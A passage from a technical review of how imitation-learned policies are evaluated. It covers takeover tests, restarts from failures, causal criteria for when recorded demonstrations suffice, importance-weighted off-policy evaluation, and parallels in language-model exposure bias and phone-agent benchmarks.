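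A takeover in mid-motion cannot show a failure to start at all. SmolVLA and π0.5 differed mainly in whether Cowling's arm started, so takeovers from a moving arm might make them look equally good. (The match might not be exact, because the rollouts in which SmolVLA started may have been the easier ones.)

Cowling also found that a change in training could affect whether the arm started moving while barely changing held-out error. Two untrimmed Diffusion Policy models that used a running average of their weights started in 12 of 20 rollouts, while their counterparts without averaging started in 2 of 20. Held-out error differed by at most 1.5% in any pair of models compared. A test that began with the arm already moving would miss this difference in starting.

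### Plotting success against the takeover point

Each mistake depends differently on the prefix, so running takeovers at several points in the same demonstrations and plotting the imitator's success may be a way to diagnose a mistake. This follows from the theory but has not been tested as a diagnostic method. Li and colleagues, who restart robots from recorded failures, list restarts from several points along each failure as future work.

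The curve should be compared with the expert's own success rate from the same takeover points. If the demonstrations are a fair sample, that rate is the same at every point, because handing over from the expert to the expert changes nothing. However, test designers often choose demonstrations that succeeded, so the recorded expert scores 100% by selection. If a firm grip slips one time in ten, even the expert would succeed only 90% of the time when repeating the grip from a restored state. Rerunning the expert from the same states gives a fairer comparison, and this is easy if the expert is a program.

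The success rate can rise with later takeovers even without a causal mistake, because less of the task remains. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of ruining the task at each of 100 steps, whether it or the expert took the earlier steps. It succeeds in 37% of full rollouts, 61% of takeovers at step 50 and 90% of takeovers at step 90. With a constant risk like this, the success rate for takeovers at the halfway point is the square root of the full-rollout success rate. A higher rate could mean that the first half is harder, or that the imitator's own actions in the first half make the second half harder.

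Comparing runs at the same stage of the task separates the effect of having less work left from the effect of how the episode reached that stage. Suppose an imitator succeeds in 40% of full rollouts and 90% of halfway takeovers, and reaches halfway by itself in 60% of rollouts. It then finishes two thirds of the rollouts that reach halfway (0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67). The remaining work is the same as in a takeover, so the drop from 90% to 67% must come from differences in how the episode reached halfway. The drop would probably be larger if we could include the rollouts that failed before halfway.

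The imitator's first half could cause the drop by leaving objects in awkward positions or by filling its memory with its own actions. A tester could check the effect of memory by restoring the situation the imitator reached and replacing only its record of past actions. A clear improvement would suggest that the original record contributed to the drop, but a fall in success would be hard to interpret because the artificial record may be unfamiliar to the imitator.

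| Shape of the curve | Mistake it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Low at the first step, then high | Failure to start | An unfamiliar starting scene |
| A gradual rise | Compounding error | Less of the task remaining |
| A jump just after the expert changes action | Relying on an effect of that action | The expert has just done the hardest part |
| A rise over the expert's first few actions | Self-delusion | Useful information that would help any imitator |
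| A dip in the middle | Trouble continuing a movement already under way | A badly restored state or memory |

Scoring only the end of a long episode would help detect self-delusion. In the bandit, an interventional imitator eventually finds the best arm from any takeover point, so its last few pulls should be about as good as the expert's. A self-deluding imitator's last pulls would be much worse after a takeover at the start than after a long prefix.

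Testing every step would require too many trials, so testing a few points is more practical. The most useful are probably the first step, one point before and one after each important change in the expert's action, and one late in the task. Using the same demonstrations and random seeds at each point would make the comparison less noisy.

Liu and colleagues measured something close to a three-point curve with the robot policy that turned on a prohibited stove after nearly every takeover but never from a normal start. Here, a higher rate of turning on the stove means a worse policy. The shorter task is unlikely to explain such a large jump, since the policy's training had covered only the beginning of the task.

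Liu and colleagues then trained policies to hold still at every stage of a prohibited task. Across three sets of tasks, completion after takeover averaged 1.3%, compared with 99.7% for the original policies. This supports the explanation that the earlier training had covered too few stages. They also found that some other policies left a task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding. A plot of completion alone would not distinguish dropping the bottle from holding it safely.

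### Who begins the episode and who finishes it

A similar choice arises when researchers train programs to build an answer step by step. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) describes a general procedure in which a roll-in policy takes the program to some step, the program tries an alternative action there, and a roll-out policy finishes the answer so that the training method can measure the answer's quality. DAgger corresponds to rolling in with the learned policy and rolling out with the expert, which is the reverse of a takeover test.

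Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, analysed which combinations are good for training. They prove that rolling in with the expert can leave a policy with almost no training error and still let it perform much worse than the expert. Their example has two decisions:

1. At the first decision, the expert chooses a, but b would be equally good if the expert made the second decision.
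2. After a, the right second choice is c. After b, it is f.

If the expert always rolls in, meaning it chooses the actions that lead up to each training decision, the policy practises the second decision only after a, and learns to choose c there. It may also learn to choose b at the first decision, because the expert finishes every training example and makes b look harmless. If so, when the policy acts alone, it chooses b and reaches a decision it has never practised.

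A takeover test can miss the same problem. If the expert makes the first decision, the imitator takes over after *a*, correctly chooses *c*, and passes. The imitator reaches the situation it can't handle only if it takes over before the first decision.

Chang and colleagues compared roll-in policies on detecting network intrusions, labelling parts of speech and finding the grammatical structure of sentences. Their results are slightly more mixed than their conclusion that rolling in with the expert is always bad. In 18 comparisons that held the task, expert and roll-out policy fixed, rolling in with the learned policy did better in 16 and tied in one. In the remaining case, which involved grammatical structure, it scored 86.9% and rolling in with the expert scored 88.2%. The differences in part-of-speech labelling were at most 0.03 percentage points.

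These experiments varied how programs were trained, so they are only indirect evidence about testing. But Chang and colleagues' explanation, that an expert's earlier steps lead to unrealistically good situations, applies to testing as well as training.

Reversing a takeover test, so that the imitator begins and the expert finishes, shows how much damage the imitator does before the expert steps in. If the expert usually succeeds, the imitator's early mistakes are recoverable. But the reversed test cannot show whether the imitator could have recovered by itself. Chang and colleagues likewise prove that rolling out with an expert who isn't optimal can hide compounding errors during training.

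A lemma in Chang and colleagues' paper shows that the per-step losses add up to the same total in both tests, but the two tests can assign the loss to different steps. If a careless first action causes damage that only the expert can repair, the reversed test may show almost no loss at that action and assign the loss to a much later step, when the expert no longer has time to repair it.

### Restarting from the imitator's own failures

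A test can check whether an imitator recovers from its mistakes by starting from mistakes it has made, as Li and colleagues did in FailPoint-X. One person watched each failed run and marked an interval during which the failure had begun. Every policy then restarted from the middle of that interval and had 1,200 control steps, or one minute, to finish the task.

On the 240 failures in the main comparison, the original policy recovered in 22.2% of attempts. Further training on ordinary demonstrations barely changed this rate (22.5%), while training on human recoveries raised it to 51.9%. Some of the original policy's recoveries may have come from getting more time or a second try. But from the 154 points where the original policy failed all three attempts, the policy trained on recoveries succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the policy trained further on ordinary demonstrations.

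The human operator succeeded in about 89% of attempts from the failures used for training. This is only roughly comparable with the original policy's 22.2%, because the operator started from different failures and had up to 1,800 steps. But giving the original policy 1,800 steps raised its rate only to 23.2%, which suggests that most of its failures began in situations from which a competent operator could still finish the task. In terms of DAgger's bound, a single mistake often did limited harm, so learning to recover was worthwhile.

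Training on recoveries also lowered success from normal starts, from 43.9% to 14.0%. Li and colleagues attribute part of this drop to slower movements learned from the human operator, so not all of it is lost skill. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training data gave 45.3% recovery and 27.5% success from normal starts.

Restarts from failures cover the drifted situations that expert prefixes leave out, but they don't show why the policy drifted. A policy that misjudges distances and one that follows a misleading cue could both end up with the gripper beside the object. FailPoint-X also clears stored observations and queued actions before each restart. This gives every policy the same start, but it could free a policy that was stuck because of its own history. A test for this latching would have to save the history and restart the policy both with and without it.

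Li and colleagues describe another project, Kintsugi-VLA, that estimates an expert's chance of recovery at different moments of a failed run. This is close to the reversed test, in which the robot's policy starts the task and an expert finishes it. Comparing these estimates with the policy's own recovery rate from the same moments would show when the policy can no longer recover and whether the expert still could.

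### Changing the starting state

A demonstration always contains correlations created by the expert's behavior. Changing the starting state can break them, because no earlier action has yet linked the misleading input to the rest of the scene. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to find inputs that an imitator should ignore.

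1. They set the starting state at random, covering the full range of possible states, and recorded the expert from each one.
2. They trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers, ideally with a separate feature of the scene in each.
3. For each feature, they looked for a variable in the starting state that was statistically related both to that feature in the first frame and to the expert's actions soon afterwards.
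4. If they found no such variable, they blanked out the feature and trained the imitator on the rest.

A brake light that starts on or off at random would fail the check in step 3, because its state has no relation to where the experimenters put the pedestrian. Later in the episode, the expert's braking links the light to the pedestrian, so the same check could no longer rule it out. Randomizing the start also removes any link that the usual starting procedure might create between the scene and the light.

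Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, a coloured square showed the expert's previous action. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the position of a red dot showed it. Blanking out features worked much better than ordinary cloning on both tasks. On CartPole it did nearly as well as covering the misleading square by hand, but a gap remained on Reacher, probably because the network had not fully separated the dot from useful parts of the image.

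With unlimited demonstrations and under certain assumptions, the method provably will not remove an input the expert uses. One assumption is that the expert responds to the same things at every step, and another is that the expert pays attention only to inputs that reflect the true state. The method may still keep some misleading inputs, and it addresses only those the imitator can see, so hidden context needs other methods.

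Pfrommer and colleagues changed the expert's starting states before training. A tester could do the same for the imitator, starting the cloned driver with every combination of light on or off and pedestrian present or absent. If its braking changes with the light while the road stays the same, it is relying on the light. Expert prefixes would seldom provide this comparison, because the light and the pedestrian almost always appear together.

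Changing the arm's starting position could also help explain why a policy fails to start. If Cowling's arm stayed still in its usual rest pose but moved when it began a few centimetres away, the policy would seem to have linked that pose with staying still. If the arm stayed still in both positions, the tester could vary the lighting next, because brighter light had already helped the same checkpoints start more often.

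## When can recorded data alone tell how an imitator will perform?

Rollouts, takeover tests and changed starting states all require running the imitator, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Recordings could make this unnecessary if they were enough to guarantee that a policy learned from them will match the expert, or to calculate how well a given policy will perform. Zhang and colleagues show that either can be possible without the other.

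The arm with two trays illustrates both cases. In model 1, the expert tosses a coin and the arm drops the ball in the chosen tray. Suppose nobody recorded whether the ball survived the drop. An imitator that picks each tray as often as the expert will have the expert's success rate, but we can't calculate that rate from the recordings.

In model 2, the ball is already in a tray and only the expert knows which. Suppose the recordings do include whether each episode succeeded, and the arm accidentally goes to the other tray in 5% of episodes, whichever one the expert chose, so the expert succeeds 95% of the time. The expert chooses each tray half the time, and the accidents show that the arm finds nothing at the tray the expert didn't choose. We can therefore calculate that an imitator without the expert's knowledge will succeed in 50% of rollouts, so it cannot match the expert.

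This calculation is called front-door adjustment. If a is the tray the expert chose and m is the tray the arm reached, then

P(Y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) × Σₐ′ P(Y | a′, m) × P(a′)

It requires that the action affects the outcome only through m, and that hidden context affects m only through the action.

### When cloning will match the expert

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy that produces the same outcome distribution as the expert in every causal model with the assumed graph. They test for this with the π-backdoor criterion.

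1. Choose a set Z of inputs that the imitator can see before it acts.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
3. Check that Z blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome, following arrows in either direction.

Including a variable in Z blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, the path is already blocked, and including the variable or one of its effects opens it.

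If Z passes, we can compare the expert with an imitator that sees only Z:

- with the expert acting: P(Y) = Σ P(z) × P(a | z) × P(Y | a, z)
- with the imitator acting: P(Y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) × π(a | z) × P(Y | a, z)

The last factor is the same in both lines because Z blocks the hidden links between action and outcome. Copying the expert's choices given Z therefore makes the two lines equal, even if nobody recorded Y.

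Zhang and colleagues apply the criterion to drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind respond to. If the light affects both the driver's acceleration and the outcome, nothing in the footage blocks the path that connects them through the light, and the criterion is not met. In a numerical version where speeds and positions carry no information about the light, the expert always succeeds, while an imitator that reproduces the recorded choices perfectly succeeds half the time.

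Without the arrow from the light to the outcome, the graph passes the test. The light still influences the driver, but knowing its color doesn't help predict the outcome once we know the speeds, positions and acceleration. A policy cloned from the footage then matches the expert's performance.

Giving an imitator another input can make its outcomes match the expert's less closely, even when that input helps predict the expert's actions. In a simulation based on motorway data, one imitator used only the speed of the car in front, and its outcomes had almost the same distribution as the expert's (a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match). A second imitator also used the braking of a car on the left, and the distance rose to 0.2937. That car's braking helps predict the expert's action because both drivers respond to the same tail light. But weather also affects the braking, so the second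 imitator's actions depended on the weather in a way the expert's did not. Held-out error would still favour the second imitator, because it has more information about what the expert will do.

The criterion is exact in the sense that if no set Z satisfies it, there is at least one model with that graph in which no policy matches the expert's performance. In other models with the same graph, a policy may still match it.

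### Matching a substitute for the outcome

Recorded data can sometimes show that an imitator will match the expert even when the causal graph alone cannot. Suppose nobody recorded whether customers were satisfied with a delivery, but we know whether each parcel arrived intact. If the driver's action and the hidden context affect satisfaction only through the parcel's condition, S, then S is a *surrogate* for satisfaction. An imitator that delivers as many intact parcels as the expert will satisfy as many customers.

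With two possible actions, the imitator should choose action 1 with probability

[P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(a = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(a = 0))]

Front-door adjustment can supply the interventional terms if the causal graph allows it. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the good result occurs in 82% of demonstrations. An imitator that always chose action 0 would match that rate, while one that always chose action 1 would get the good result only 18% of the time. The expert picks action 0 in 82% of episodes, but a clone that copied this frequency would get the good result only about 70% of the time.

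This method works only if some mixture of actions can reach the expert's average. In model 2 of the tray example, both choices succeed half the time, so no mixture reaches 95%. Even if the averages match, the imitator may succeed and fail in different episodes from the expert.

### Several actions in a row

An imitator doesn't always need the information the expert used. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns and an imitator that has cameras but no microphone. The positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so an imitator with views to the front, rear and side can match the expert exactly. Without the side view, its success rate is 50%, compared with 100% for the expert.

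Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences of actions by working backwards from the last one. Each action must either pass the backdoor test or have no effect on the outcome once the imitator controls all later actions. A later action can therefore make up for an earlier one that the imitator could not copy.

Suppose the expert knows which of two trays is correct and turns the arm towards it. A label on the correct tray then comes into view, and the expert drops the ball where the arm is pointing. An imitator could learn to drop the ball wherever the arm points or to follow the label, and both rules predict the expert's second move perfectly. But the imitator has to guess the first move. If it drops the ball wherever the arm points, it fails half the time, whereas following the label lets it recover from a wrong guess as long as the arm can still reach both trays.

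Using the wrong inputs may often reduce the imitator's performance only slightly. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four graphs and compared the average rewards of expert and imitator. In a graph where a later action can repair an earlier one, the gap was 0.04% with the right inputs and 0.26% with all available inputs. In a graph where no policy is guaranteed to match the expert, it was 0.19%. The 50% success rates come from worst-case models. But random models may understate the gap for real experts, who tend to use hidden information precisely when it affects the outcome.

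### Instruments

Instrumental-variable methods use a variable, called an instrument, that changes the input for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause, instead of trying to block the hidden links. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program might wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs also change prices, but they affect sales only through the price. If higher fuel costs add 10 euros to a ticket and sales fall by 5 seats, each extra euro reduces sales by about half a seat.

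An imitator predicts the expert's action from the recent history. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* uses instruments to handle hidden noise that the expert doesn't know about. Shao and colleagues consider both this noise and context that the expert knows. The distinction matters because the imitator should reproduce the expert's response to the context but not the noise.

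Their instrument is the older history, which is free of the current noise but still helps predict the recent history. If the noise dies out after k steps, the policy π should satisfy

E[ a − π(h) | history up to k steps earlier ] = 0

One method first trains a model to continue an older history by k steps. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, because the last k steps of a real history share noise with the action the policy has to predict.

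Shao and colleagues tested this on ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Ordinary cloning failed. Their method came closer to the expert than a method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge. In the pricing task, this advantage almost disappeared at k = 20, because history from 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season.

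These methods don't need a complete causal graph, but they need other assumptions. The user has to supply k or an upper limit on it, and generally can't verify that choice from the data. If the noise isn't simply added to the action, recordings may give only upper and lower bounds on the effect. The method's worst-case loss still grows with the square of the episode's length, so compounding error remains a problem.

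### Longer tasks

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested the backdoor approach on much longer tasks. Simulated robots had to cross mazes while hidden wind or ground tremors pushed them. The four-legged "ant" could not see which way it was facing, but had a compass that the wind disturbed. Causal imitators ignored the compass, which ordinary imitators used. The humanoid robot had a vibration sensor with a similar fault.

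| Success rate | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning with causal inputs | Best causal method with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Choosing the right inputs helped greatly in the ant mazes but did not prevent compounding error. Causal cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps. In the large ant maze and the medium humanoid maze, where successful runs were longer, it reached 71% and 31%. (In the large humanoid maze, even the expert succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.) The methods in the last column did better, but they practised in the simulator for up to two million steps, while cloning was the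 only method tested that learned from recordings alone.

Among the methods that practised, imitators given all inputs, including the compass, scored about as well as the causal ones while the disturbances followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, but their scores collapsed when the pattern changed. The experiment is mainly evidence that causal inputs help in new conditions, and rollouts in the original conditions would not have shown the difference. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the ant's hidden orientation violates the strict criterion, so the theory does not guarantee a match here.

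### Reweighting the expert's episodes

Calculating how a particular imitator will perform from somebody else's recordings is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance weighting, follows from the two formulas for the probability of an episode. If we divide the imitator's formula by the expert's, the starting conditions and the world's responses cancel, which leaves

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / expert(aₜ | hₜ, u)

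An episode with w = 2 is twice as likely under the imitator as under the expert, so it should count twice. This gives

E[ Y | do(π) ] = E[ w × Y ], averaged over the expert's episodes

If the expert's choices don't depend on u once we know the history, u drops out of the weight and we can estimate the right-hand side from recordings.

Suppose the expert grips an object firmly 80% of the time and loosely 20% of the time, while the imitator does so 60% and 40% of the time. Firm grips succeed in 90% of recordings and loose ones in 70%. The weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for firm and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for loose, and the estimate is

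0.8 × 0.75 × 90% + 0.2 × 2 × 70% = 82%

This is what the imitator would achieve (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%).

When an episode has more than one grip, its weight is the product of the weights for each grip. These products still average 1, but they become very uneven as the number of grips grows. A common rule of thumb estimates how many rollouts of the imitator would be as informative as the recordings. It divides the number of recordings by the average squared weight, which here is 1.25 to the power of the number of grips.

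| Grips per episode | Weight if every grip is firm | What 1,000 recordings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 800 rollouts |
| 10 | 0.056 | 107 rollouts |
| 20 | 0.003 | 12 rollouts |
| 50 | 0.0000006 | Less than one rollout |

A typical 50-grip recording contains ten loose grips and has a weight of about 0.01. The weights average 1 only because extremely rare recordings have huge weights, so an estimate from 1,000 recordings will usually be far too low. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias.

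The method can work even for long rollouts, and it works best when the imitator's probabilities stay very close to the expert's. A 30-second rollout on Cowling's arm has 900 frames. If the imitator chose a firm grip 79% of the time instead of the expert's 80%, 1,000 recordings with 900 choices each would still give about as much information as 570 rollouts of the imitator.

The expert's probabilities are rarely known, and the obvious way to estimate them is to clone the expert. But if the imitator being evaluated is that clone, every weight equals 1 and the estimate is simply the expert's own average. To detect any difference, we need a separate and more accurate model of the expert.

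### Missing actions and hidden reasons

The recordings must include everything the imitator might do. Suppose the expert always grips firmly and succeeds 90% of the time, while the imitator grips firmly 60% of the time and loosely otherwise. Each recording then has a weight of 0.6, and the estimated success rate is 0.6 × 90% = 54%, which treats every loose grip as a failure. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of recordings raises the estimate to 90%, which assumes loose grips succeed as often as firm ones. The true rate could be anywhere between 54% and 94%, depending on how often loose grips succeed.

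Here, the average weight of 0.6 means that the recordings cover only 60% of the imitator's episodes. With ten grips per episode, coverage falls to 0.6%. An imitator that outputs a single steering angle has this problem at every step, because the expert almost never chose exactly that angle.

A hidden confounder can make the estimate wrong without any such warning. In Ortega and colleagues' box game, an imitator that picks at random opens each box as often as the expert, who knows where the prize is. Every weight is therefore 1, and the recordings seem to cover both actions. The imitator's estimated chance of winning the prize is 100%, but its true chance is 50%.

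If the expert makes a mistake one time in ten, the estimate is 90%. The correct weights divide by the probability of the expert's choice given the prize's location, so they are 0.5/0.9 for a right choice and 0.5/0.1 for a wrong one. These weights give the true answer, 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.5. But nobody can calculate them from recordings that omit what the expert knew.

### When nobody recorded the outcome

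Many sets of demonstrations contain only observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in such cases, the recordings and the graph are not enough to calculate an imitator's performance, however many recordings there are.

If the recordings don't include the outcome, people can often watch them and mark successes, provided the outcome is visible. A surrogate can also help, but we have to learn from another source how it relates to the outcome. If the expert's performance is imitable, a successful imitator will do as well as the expert, so we can measure the expert's performance instead. Without that measurement, we can't get a success rate from a guarantee that the imitator matches the expert.

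The recordings must also include failures. If someone kept only successful demonstrations, Y is 1 in all of them, and importance weighting will predict close to 100% success for any policy whose actions the recordings cover.

### What to do without the causal graph

All these guarantees depend on knowing something about how the recordings arose, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that this generally can't be learned from the recordings alone. Kumor and colleagues acknowledge that the user must provide the causal graph. Tagor and colleagues warn that omitting an arrow from the graph, such as one from a hidden cause to the action, can lead to choosing the wrong inputs and learning a biased policy.

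The objection is serious, but an engineer doesn't need to be certain about every arrow. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing it, because a drawn arrow may represent an effect of any size, including zero. The engineer can therefore draw all the doubtful arrows and hidden causes. If an input set still passes the backdoor test, it would also pass without them. However, input sets will fail the test more often on such a cautious graph.

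Recordings that fail the test may still limit the possible answers, which is called partial identification. In the box game with a perfect expert, half the recordings show the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize. An imitator that opened box 1 in those episodes would have found it too. In the other half, we don't know what was in box 1. The chance of finding a prize by always opening box 1 is therefore between 50% and 100%. We don't need to assume anything about what the expert knew to get this range. The true chance is 50%, so an engineer who planned for the worst case would have been right.

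Bounds can also help choose a policy, for example by picking the one with the best worst case. Tagor and colleagues report that Ruan and colleagues use partial identification for imitation, and that assumptions about the reward can narrow the resulting bounds enough for the imitator to outperform the expert.

Sensitivity analysis gives narrower bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden context can affect the expert. Suppose this context changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of Γ. The correct weight for a single action is then at most Γ times the weight we calculate, so the true failure rate is at most Γ times the recorded one. In the box game with an expert who errs one time in ten, the probability of opening a given box can fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so Γ is 5. The recorded failure rate is 10%, so the upper bound is 50%, which equals the true rate.

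We can't determine Γ from the recordings, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. If an imitator's estimated failure rate is 2% and we would accept up to 6%, hidden context would have to change the expert's probabilities by more than a factor of 3 to push the true rate above that limit. The bounds soon become useless for long episodes because the factors multiply across steps. A factor of 2 at each of ten steps allows the failure rate to be as much as 1,024 times the estimate.

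When the possible error is large, a few trials can be more useful than further analysis, because they are often enough to rule out a badly wrong causal assumption. If we inferred from the recordings that a random choice always wins the prize, when it actually wins half the time, opening five boxes at random would reveal at least one frog 97% of the time. Measuring the success rate precisely would take far more trials.

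If letting the imitator act is too risky, the expert can stay in control while a random draw occasionally replaces one of the expert's actions with a different safe action. Hidden context can't influence the draw, and we know its probabilities, so the weight for that step is correct. But as in a reversed takeover test, the expert handles everything afterwards, so the result doesn't show how the imitator would perform from there.

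## Does the same gap appear in language models and software agents?

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, also produces an imitator. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This is behaviour cloning in which the writers are the experts, the next token is the action and the text so far is the history. The loss on text kept out of training is the held-out error. Generating text is a rollout, because the model draws a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

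Language models can fall into self-delusion because writers usually know things that their text leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives the example of a model with no information about who wrote a research paper that guesses "Maxwell". A person who names Maxwell has probably seen the paper, so the model may treat its own guess as equally good evidence and continue as though Maxwell were the author.

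### The same words from two writers

Ortega and colleagues state the difference for a text of four words, where a person supplies the first and third and the model writes the second:

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

Pretraining teaches the model the left side, which would be correct if a person had written all three earlier words. The right side is calculated without using the model's own choice as evidence, as is the interventional policy in the bandit.

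The x's can also be whole sentences, as in the imagined fast-food conversation that opens their paper. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the model says cheeseburgers. The customer objects that the menu has tacos. The model agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each dish is equally likely to be on the menu, employees in the training text name the right one 95% of the time, and customers are four times as likely to object when the answer is wrong. If an employee had said "cheeseburgers", that answer would put the odds of cheeseburgers being right at 19 to 1, and a customer's objection would cut them to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. If the model guessed "cheeseburgers", only the objection is evidence, and the probability is 20%. A model that treats its guess as an employee's answer will therefore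 tend to repeat it.

Chat systems mark which turns the model wrote, so the input contains the information needed to avoid the mistake, but the model still has to learn to use it. Ortega and colleagues point out that either party might write any given sentence, so training has to cover each sentence both as the user's and as the model's.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of self-delusion. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) had language models from 2024 play simple games after reading up to 512 expert episodes. The models tended to repeat actions. In the Atari game Phoenix, where holding down the fire button releases only one shot, none beat a player that pressed buttons at random. But the models mostly did better when shown their own previous actions, and a model misled mainly by those actions should do worse.

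### Training on the model's own text

Later training can reduce or worsen the problem, depending on how it uses the model's text. Ortega and colleagues warn that if this text is added to the next training set as though people had written it, training will only reinforce the model's mistakes. Training that also includes the results of the model's actions can correct those mistakes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tests the second case with a padlock that has 15 switches. The model learned from players who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five varied, so the model could only guess those. It learned that the padlock opens once a player has finished flipping switches, which was true for the experts but not when the model was guessing.

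The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, labelling failures as failures. The divergence between its predicted probabilities for the padlock and the true ones fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mainly removed false confidence.

A model can make a similar mistake about its own future actions. In a card game with three moves, choosing diamonds every time always wins, while starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows. Suppose a model learns from random players and then has to produce a winning game. Random players who start with diamonds win only a quarter of their games, so two thirds of all winning games start with hearts. The model therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time, although it would always win after starting with diamonds. Retraining it on its own winning games raises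 the share that start with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

Developers commonly turn a pretrained model into an assistant by using human ratings to train it on its own answers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* argues that this training may reduce both mistakes, but its experiments used only small models and games.

### Exposure bias

Language researchers have argued about compounding error under the name "exposure bias". Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used the term in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* because training exposes a model only to correct prefixes, while in use it has to continue its own text.

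In 2015, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed an early remedy called scheduled sampling, which replaces some words in the training text with the model's guesses. It resembles DAgger, but no expert says what should follow the guess. The target is still the next word of the original text, even if no person would have written it after the replacement. Huszár showed that year that this can teach a model the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data.

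It is less clear how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared how well models continued human text and their own text, which is in effect a takeover test. The difference was limited and did not seem to grow as the text got longer. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors do accumulate, and that average loss on human text does not capture this. Both papers studied models much smaller than today's.

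*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a different failure, which begins during training. The models received a map on which several paths leave the same starting point, and had to write out the path to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because each later point has a single way onward. In training, the models predicted these later steps from a prefix that already contained the correct first step, so they learned to follow the links but not to choose a path. With five paths, such a model picks the right one a fifth of the time.

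This failure doesn't depend on drift, since the first choice is already a guess. An average over all tokens can hide it because every later token is easy to predict from the correct prefix. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal did learn the task. Frydenlund (2025) later showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that models of the same type can also learn the forward version if the training supervision changes, so the failure is not a fixed limit on models that write one token at a time.

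### Phone agents on recordings and on live apps

Software agents built on language models can operate a phone by tapping, swiping and typing. Developers often score them by a form of held-out error. At each step in a recording of a person using a phone, they give the agent the recorded screen and history and check whether its action matches the person's.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared offline scores on recorded benchmarks with live success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working Android apps. A fit to the scores from one benchmark accounted for 47% of the variation in live success (R² = 0.47), and a fit to the scores from another accounted for 40%.

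One proposed test keeps the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history and stops at the first action that differs from the recording. It measures how far the agent gets, which is similar to counting flawless demonstrations, as Foster and colleagues' analysis suggests.

The reported R² for this test is 0.93, but a straight line fitted to the paper's two scores for each of eleven model versions gives only about 0.60 for progress through the task. The higher figure probably comes from fewer models or another kind of fit.

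*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller improvement with a similar method. Its test also keeps the agent's own history where its actions match the recorded ones, but after a mismatch it inserts the recorded action and continues. Across six models, R² with AndroidWorld success rose from 0.48 to 0.62. The fitted curves have three free parameters, which is a lot for six points, so the improvement is suggestive at best. The paper describes the test as an approximation and not a substitute for live evaluation.

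Lu and colleagues' training results suggest more strongly that an agent's own history matters. Reinforcement learning on recorded histories raised a model's live success only from 14.9% to 15.7%, or about one extra task. When training used the same recordings but kept the model's own actions and reasoning in the history, success reached 30.4%. That version also rewarded actions that led to later matches with the recordings, so the history may not explain the whole gain.

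### When a correct action counts as wrong

Tests that compare an agent's actions with a person's recorded ones can penalise a good action, such as reaching a page through the search box when the person used a menu. Path distance has the same flaw in driving. *GUI-Libra* (2026) constructs an example in which an agent's offline score doubles while its real success falls.

| Chance that the agent chooses | Before | After |
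|---|---|---|
| The recorded action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Another action that works | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| An action that fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Real success | 0.9 | 0.5 |

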